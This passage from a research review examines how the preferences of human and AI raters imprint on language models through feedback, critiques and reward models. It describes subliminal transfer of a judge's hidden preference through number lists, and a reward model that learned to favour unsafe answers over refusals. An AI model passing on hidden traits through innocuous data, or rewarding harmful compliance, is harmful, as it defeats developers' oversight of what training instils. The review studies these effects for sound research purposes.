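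The researchers calculated how much more probable each list became when they told the judge that it loved cats, and counted the list with the largest increase as the judge's choice. A human rater who loves cats has no such probabilities to compare, and would probably choose between lists of numbers more or less at random.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used scores from a judge that preferred a particular animal to train a student by reinforcement learning. They tested 46 combinations of models, animals and types of text, and found clear transfer of the preference to the student in 17. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%. When the judge came from a different family of models, its preference still changed which lists it favored, and so influenced the student's training, but Kim and Choi detected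 no transfer of the preference.

Some judges favored larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal named in their instructions. Changing "You love" to "You hate" left most of these preferences in place, so much of the signal came from the animal's name rather than from anything like a persona that loves animals.

Persona selection doesn't need a shared origin, because it relies on associations that models learn from human writing. If physicians' phrasing tends to appear alongside physicians' opinions, a model could connect the two no matter who wrote the training text. Persona selection is therefore a more plausible route for human influence than subliminal learning, but the experiments with number lists are not evidence for persona selection.

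### Feedback written for an assigned persona

A direct test would assign critics different personas, have them critique the same answers, and train a model on each critic's feedback. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this. It defined four personas for an assistant: warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. Given a description of one persona, a Qwen model wrote critiques explaining what an answer should change or keep to fit that persona.

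A small model learned each persona separately. For each word fragment in the model's own answer, training moved the model's probabilities toward those of a frozen copy that was given the persona description and the critique. The small model was given neither, so it had to learn to show the persona without them. Training skipped answers that the critic considered good enough.

The researchers combined the four personas with a system that picks the right one for each request. A judge model compared the answers with those from other methods, with ties counted as half a win. The new method's win rate was 61.7% against describing the persona in a prompt and 59.6% against training with the persona description but no critiques. The second result shows that the model learned something from the critiques that it did not learn from the description alone.

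These results show that critiques can help give a model a chosen persona. That persona describes the assistant the researchers wanted, not the critic, so a critic given the "warm" description could still write a cold comment about an answer's lack of warmth. The main test measured how well answers fit the requested persona, so it can't show whether warm models acquired other traits, such as optimism or a reluctance to disagree.

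One trait, hedging, varied even when the persona descriptions stayed the same. Shen and colleagues tried two ways of measuring the gap between the model's probabilities and the frozen copy's, and the impersonal model hedged more with one of them, so not every difference in hedging comes from the critic.

In a second experiment, the feedback did come from characters with their own preferences. A model played students who wanted either direct explanations or questions that let them reason for themselves, and the students' replies served as feedback for a tutor. The tutors learned to teach the way the students wanted, which is different from becoming like the students. For example, a student's complaint that "You're just telling me facts again" trains a tutor to ask questions rather than to complain. Many human critics may likewise be describing the assistant they want rather than themselves.

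## How can a writer's influence be measured and reduced?

To tell whether a model has picked up a critic's own style or the style the critic asked for, researchers need to vary the two separately. They could do this with existing methods.

### An experiment that would isolate an imprint

Suppose we want to know whether physicians' critiques leave a different imprint from crowdworkers'. The experiment could run as follows:

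1. Collect 2,000 prompts with one answer each. Include questions like the one about rice, which a model can answer in many styles.
2. Recruit 100 physicians and 100 crowdworkers, and randomly divide each profession into four groups of 25.
3. Have every group critique all 2,000 answers under the same guideline and without AI, so that each person writes 80 critiques.
4. Train a separate copy of one model on each group's critiques, and repeat each training run three times with different random seeds.
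5. Give all 24 models new prompts. Judges who don't know which model wrote an answer then measure its length, hedging and warmth.

Nobody can randomly assign people to be physicians. But the random groups show how much models differ just because different individuals wrote the critiques, and the repeated training runs show how much they differ by chance. The difference between the physicians' models and the crowdworkers' would have to be clearly larger than both of these differences.

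The guideline and the form that people fill in have to stay the same when writers are compared. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a form for labeling hate speech, then trained a separate model on each version's labels. The models' predictions differed considerably, so the effect of a different form could be mistaken for a difference between writers.

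Each group should supply the same number of critiques, but the critiques can differ in length. If physicians write longer critiques than crowdworkers, cutting them to match would remove part of what the experiment is meant to measure.

#### Separating wording from content

So far, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of what physicians say from the effect of how they say it. To separate them, an editor would rewrite every critique in two styles while keeping its content. The critique of the rice answer might become "Cooling: good. Drop the hedge. Number first." in the blunt version, and "I liked the tip about cooling! Could you start with the number instead of a hedge?" in the warm one. Both versions need editing because comparing an edited critique with an unedited one would also measure the effect of editing. Other people should then list the changes requested in each version to check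 that the lists match.

The table shows invented results for how many of the trained models' answers contain a hedge.

| Who supplied the content | Blunt wording | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | 26% |
| Crowdworkers | 30% | 36% |

Here, content accounts for a 10-percentage-point difference and wording for 6 points. If warm wording had raised hedging only with the crowdworkers' content, the two would have interacted, and the result could not be attributed to either alone.

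A writer's influence also depends on the training method, so the researchers should train some models on the critiques themselves and others on revised answers. Little of a critique's wording is likely to appear in a revision.

### The closest tests so far

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether people's prose leaves an imprint. The researchers used two datasets in which the same four people had labeled pairs of sentences and explained each label. In one dataset, the annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another. The researchers then trained a separate add-on to a small Qwen model on each person's labels and explanations.

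Writers had individual habits, but these were easy to miss in a single explanation. On the first dataset, a classifier given one explanation identified its writer 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its accuracy rose to 96.4% when it received the average of 50 explanations by the same person.

The trained models picked up these habits. Given groups of a model's explanations, a classifier assigned an average probability of 0.85 to the person the model had trained on, compared with 0.24 before training. But when an AI judge was given one explanation at a time, it matched the model to the right person only 30% of the time, and 51% on the second dataset.

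This is good evidence that a model can learn one person's way of explaining things. But the texts were explanations of labels, not critiques, and the models wrote more of the same kind of text. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the habits appeared in answers to ordinary questions, and their classifier responded to reasoning as well as style.

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with ratings. Two PhD researchers and three AI models each scored the same 2,000 research ideas. For each rater, the team trained a reward model on that rater's scores, then used it to train a small model to propose ideas.

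The reward model trained on the first researcher's scores predicted that researcher's preferences 76.6% of the time, and the model trained on the second researcher's scores predicted them 74.7% of the time. For the second researcher's preferences, the model trained on their own scores was right 80.0% of the time and the other model 74.6%. Most of what the reward models learned was therefore common to both researchers, with a smaller part specific to each.

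The AI raters also compared ideas from the finished models, after another model had rewritten the ideas in neutral language. In all six comparisons, each rater favored the model trained on its own scores, choosing that model's ideas between 63% and 97% of the time. Each comparison had only 30 judgments. The two people compared their models only with GPT-4.1. One chose their own model's ideas 19 times out of 30 and the other 17, which could easily be chance. Having each person judge the other's model would have taken little extra work and been much more informative.

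### How many ratings would it take?

Statistical power is an experiment's chance of detecting an effect of a given size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests using it to decide how many questions a new test needs. For a choice between two answers, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of ratings as

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

where δ is the distance from an even split. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. To detect Juzek and Ward's 52.4% preference for overused words, δ is 0.024 and

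n ≈ 2.8² / (4 × 0.024²) ≈ 3,400

The number of ratings is large because the preference is small compared with the noise. With n independent ratings, the standard error of the share is about 0.5/√n, or 0.86 percentage points for 3,400 ratings. A result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50% to count as significant. For 80% of experiments to reach significance, the true share has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, for a total of 2.8 standard errors, or 2.4 points. Detecting a preference half as large would take four times as many ratings.

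The formula assumes that ratings are independent, but one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. If each person gives m ratings with a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 ratings per person and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95, so the experiment needs about 6,600 ratings from 330 people. A correlation of 0.05 is plausible, since it would arise if people's rates of choosing the favored words had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

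Ratings of the same pair of texts also resemble each other. Juzek and Ward had 4,039 ratings, which would have been enough if all of them had been independent. But their regression had a standard error of about 1.6 points, which we would expect from only about 980 independent ratings. The experiment would have needed more pairs of texts, because recruiting more people might not have solved the problem. There were only 30 pairs, and if ratings of the same pair had a correlation of just 0.01, even an unlimited number of raters would provide no more information than 3,000 independent ratings.

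Comparing two groups takes even more data. To detect a 2.4-point difference between Nigerian and American raters, for instance, researchers would need about 6,800 independent ratings from each group.

#### Why trained models need fewer answers but more groups

A difference may be much easier to see in a trained model. If training turns a 52.4% preference into a habit the model shows 72% of the time, about 40 independent answers would distinguish that habit from an even split. But training also amplifies preferences that a group showed by chance, so even thousands of answers from one model can't show whether another group of the same kind of people would have produced the same habit.

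The number of separate groups therefore matters more than the number of answers. Suppose every model trained on physicians' critiques hedges less than every model trained on crowdworkers' critiques. With three groups from each profession, a split this perfect would occur by chance 10% of the time, counting splits in either direction. With four groups from each, it would occur 2.9% of the time, so the proposed experiment uses four.

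Lee recommends a pilot with 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the size of an effect. That works for large effects but not for one like this, because the standard error with 50 judgments is about 7 points. A small study that found no imprint would be very weak evidence that none exists.

### What averaging removes

Before trying to reduce a writer's influence, a developer has to decide whether it is unwanted. Nobody at OpenAI wanted goblins in ChatGPT's answers, but Gu and colleagues deliberately gave a model one researcher's taste. Removing accidental influence is partly a technical problem, but a developer who wants a model to have a writer's influence also has to decide whose judgment it should follow.

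The simplest way to reduce one person's influence is to pool many people's feedback. Suppose individuals choose hedged answers 52.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people. A random group of 25 would typically average within about 2 points of 52.4%, and a group of 400 within about half a point. Adding more people mostly cancels out individual quirks but doesn't remove the shared preference for hedging.

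When groups of raters want opposite things, pooling their choices can produce a model that suits few of them. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 simulated raters, 20 programmed to prefer concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical, formal ones. A single reward model trained on all their choices predicted new raters' choices correctly 46.9% of the time. Sorting the raters into three clusters and training a reward model for each raised this to 67.9%. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 points to 9.6.

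The paper attributes the original gap to a majority dominating the minorities, but the three simulated groups were the same size. One group's preference may instead have been easier for the pooled model to learn. The groups also differed sharply in how long they wanted answers to be, and the sorting method used length, so real people would probably be harder to separate. The experiment shows that averaging can fail in this way but doesn't measure how often it does, and Gopinadh and colleagues didn't train a chat model.

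In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty people in Malaysia judged whether answers to 107 prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three answers and three raters, who could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two raters accepted more than one answer, so keeping only one would discard another that most of the raters found acceptable.

For example, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia formed. A model trained to give only the more popular answer would leave out a reasonable interpretation.

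But the 79% figure is less striking than it looks. Participants accepted about 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, around 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure shows that people often accept several answers, but not that the discarded ones represent distinct cultural views. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they do. One discarded answer, about Malay in private companies, appealed to people because it explained the tension between national identity and business norms.

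People can also find an answer acceptable but like the winner more. A developer might reasonably train a model on the best answer, as long as the others don't count as mistakes. Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, so we don't know how much variety training would have removed.

Keeping every rating gives minority opinions some weight, and in the experiment by Ali and colleagues it reduced toxicity more than majority voting did. But it still produces a single model, which can't satisfy two conflicting preferences on the same prompt.

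### Changing what the data rewards

Developers can also find the examples from which a model learns a preference and change them, instead of averaging the preference out. Movva and colleagues did this after their feature-finding method showed that LMArena's voters disliked refusals, including refusals of harmful requests. They swapped the winning and losing answers in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a small Llama reward model on the altered data.

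The new reward model's accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2 was 46.2%, up from 8.9% for the original. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the original had learned to score unsafe answers above safe ones. A small change produced this large improvement, but 46.2% is still a poor score. Scores in other areas, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly. The researchers didn't train a chat model with the new reward model, so its effect on users' conversations is untested.

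Relabeling can remove an imprint or replace it with another. Suppose voters chose the answer that complied with a harmful request in 80 of 100 pairs. Swapping the labels on 30 of those 80 pairs would leave an even split and remove the preference. Swapping all 80 would teach the model to favor refusal every time. A developer may well want that, but the new preference would reflect the developer's judgment rather than the voters'.

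The same change also affects which models appear best. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the swapped labels, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

#### Length and persuasive wording

Developers can balance the data by length, as Singhal and colleagues did, so that longer answers aren't preferred more often than shorter ones. Balancing can remove an unwanted preference, but it can't add a better one that is missing from the data.

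Another option is to leave the ratings alone and penalize long answers during training. Gu and colleagues did not penalize ideas of up to 2,000 characters, then increased the penalty steadily to 2 points at 4,000, so an idea with 3,000 characters would lose 1 point. That is a strong deterrent, since the average taste score of the models trained for AI raters rose by only 0.57 to 1.13 points during training. But every version of their system had this penalty, so the results don't show how much it helped.

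One paper tested a way to remove the influence of wording. Before the reward model scored an idea, another model rewrote it in neutral language so that a persuasive tone couldn't raise its score. An AI rater preferred ideas from the full system to those from a version without rewriting in 45 of 76 comparisons, a difference that could be due to chance. The full system won 69 of 76 comparisons against a version without a separate check on the quality of ideas, which is a much clearer difference.

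Having a model rewrite critiques in a neutral style before training could remove each writer's manner while keeping the advice. But every critique would then have the rewriting model's manner, which might influence the trained model more than any single writer's would have.

### Modeling each rater

A developer can also keep each person's preferences separate. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, gave a model a learned representation of each annotator. This improved its predictions on six of eight datasets for tasks such as judging humor and hate speech.

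The simplest difference between raters is how they use a scale. One person might give two answers 40 and 60, while another gives them 70 and 90, although both prefer the second answer by the same amount. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a line for each rater:

rater's score = slope × reward + offset

With few ratings, a person's own line is unreliable, so the method pulls it toward the average line for everyone. The weight on the person's own line is

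ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² measures how much people really differ and V how uncertain this person's estimate is. If τ² is 4 and V is 12, the weight is 0.25. If more ratings reduce V to 1, it rises to 0.8.

On PRISM, this correction reduced the average error in predicting a person's scores by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3 on a 100-point scale. It didn't improve predictions of which answer a person would choose, because adding an offset or multiplying by a positive slope leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The correction is therefore most useful when a developer compares scores from different people. It wouldn't remove a person's preference for long answers or formal language.

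The method also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. People with unusual tastes and few ratings are particularly at risk, since the method pulls them furthest toward the average. Demographic groups could not replace individual data. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically significant relationship with the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

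Learning what individuals prefer is harder. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models recognize the answer that suits a particular user, and the best model was right 75.9% of the time. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.3 between reward models' scores for personalized answers and human ratings.

Movva and colleagues personalized only one trait, the choice between paragraphs and lists. With 16 conversations from each rater, a measure of how well the model predicted that rater's other choices improved by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but the method doesn't personalize anything else, including politics. A developer could let users choose their formatting without also giving each of them a model that shares their opinions.

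*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how people judge the severity of cyberbullying, found that adjusting one shared model improved its fit to both men's and women's judgments but left the gap between them unchanged. Separate models could represent both sets of judgments, but the designer would still have to choose whose preferences a shared assistant should follow.

### Letting people correct the model's inferences

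The rater who chose the longer rice answer for its advice about cooling also rewarded its opening hedge. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested a way for people to correct such mistakes.

A language model lists reasons someone might choose each option, then groups those reasons into a few dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. The method also finds the direction in the options' text embeddings that corresponds to each dimension. The preference model then learns how much a person cares about each dimension.

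The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each making 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what that choice suggested they liked, and could confirm or remove them. Others could adjust each statement on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows the change in accuracy at predicting a person's other choices, in percentage points. The first row compares the dimensions with random ones, and the other rows show what people's corrections added.

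| Method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions found by a language model | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirming or removing statements | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Changing statements on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Most of the benefit came from limiting the model to meaningful dimensions, which required no extra work from participants. Corrections helped in three of the four cases, and the small drop for films could be due to chance. Participants preferred the summaries that included their corrections in all four cases, even when the corrections hadn't improved accuracy, so their approval is not good evidence that a description is right.

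Wojtowicz and colleagues also found 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but didn't test them with people. These dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for the ten dimensions in each of the other two tests. The descriptions people could correct would therefore leave out much of what distinguishes one chatbot answer from another.

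Still, the rater of the rice answers could use such a tool to remove "prefers cautious openings" and keep "prefers safety advice". The risk is that people will remove preferences they have but would rather not admit to, such as liking flattery. Removing these would make the model worse at predicting their choices, but might produce an assistant closer to the one they want.
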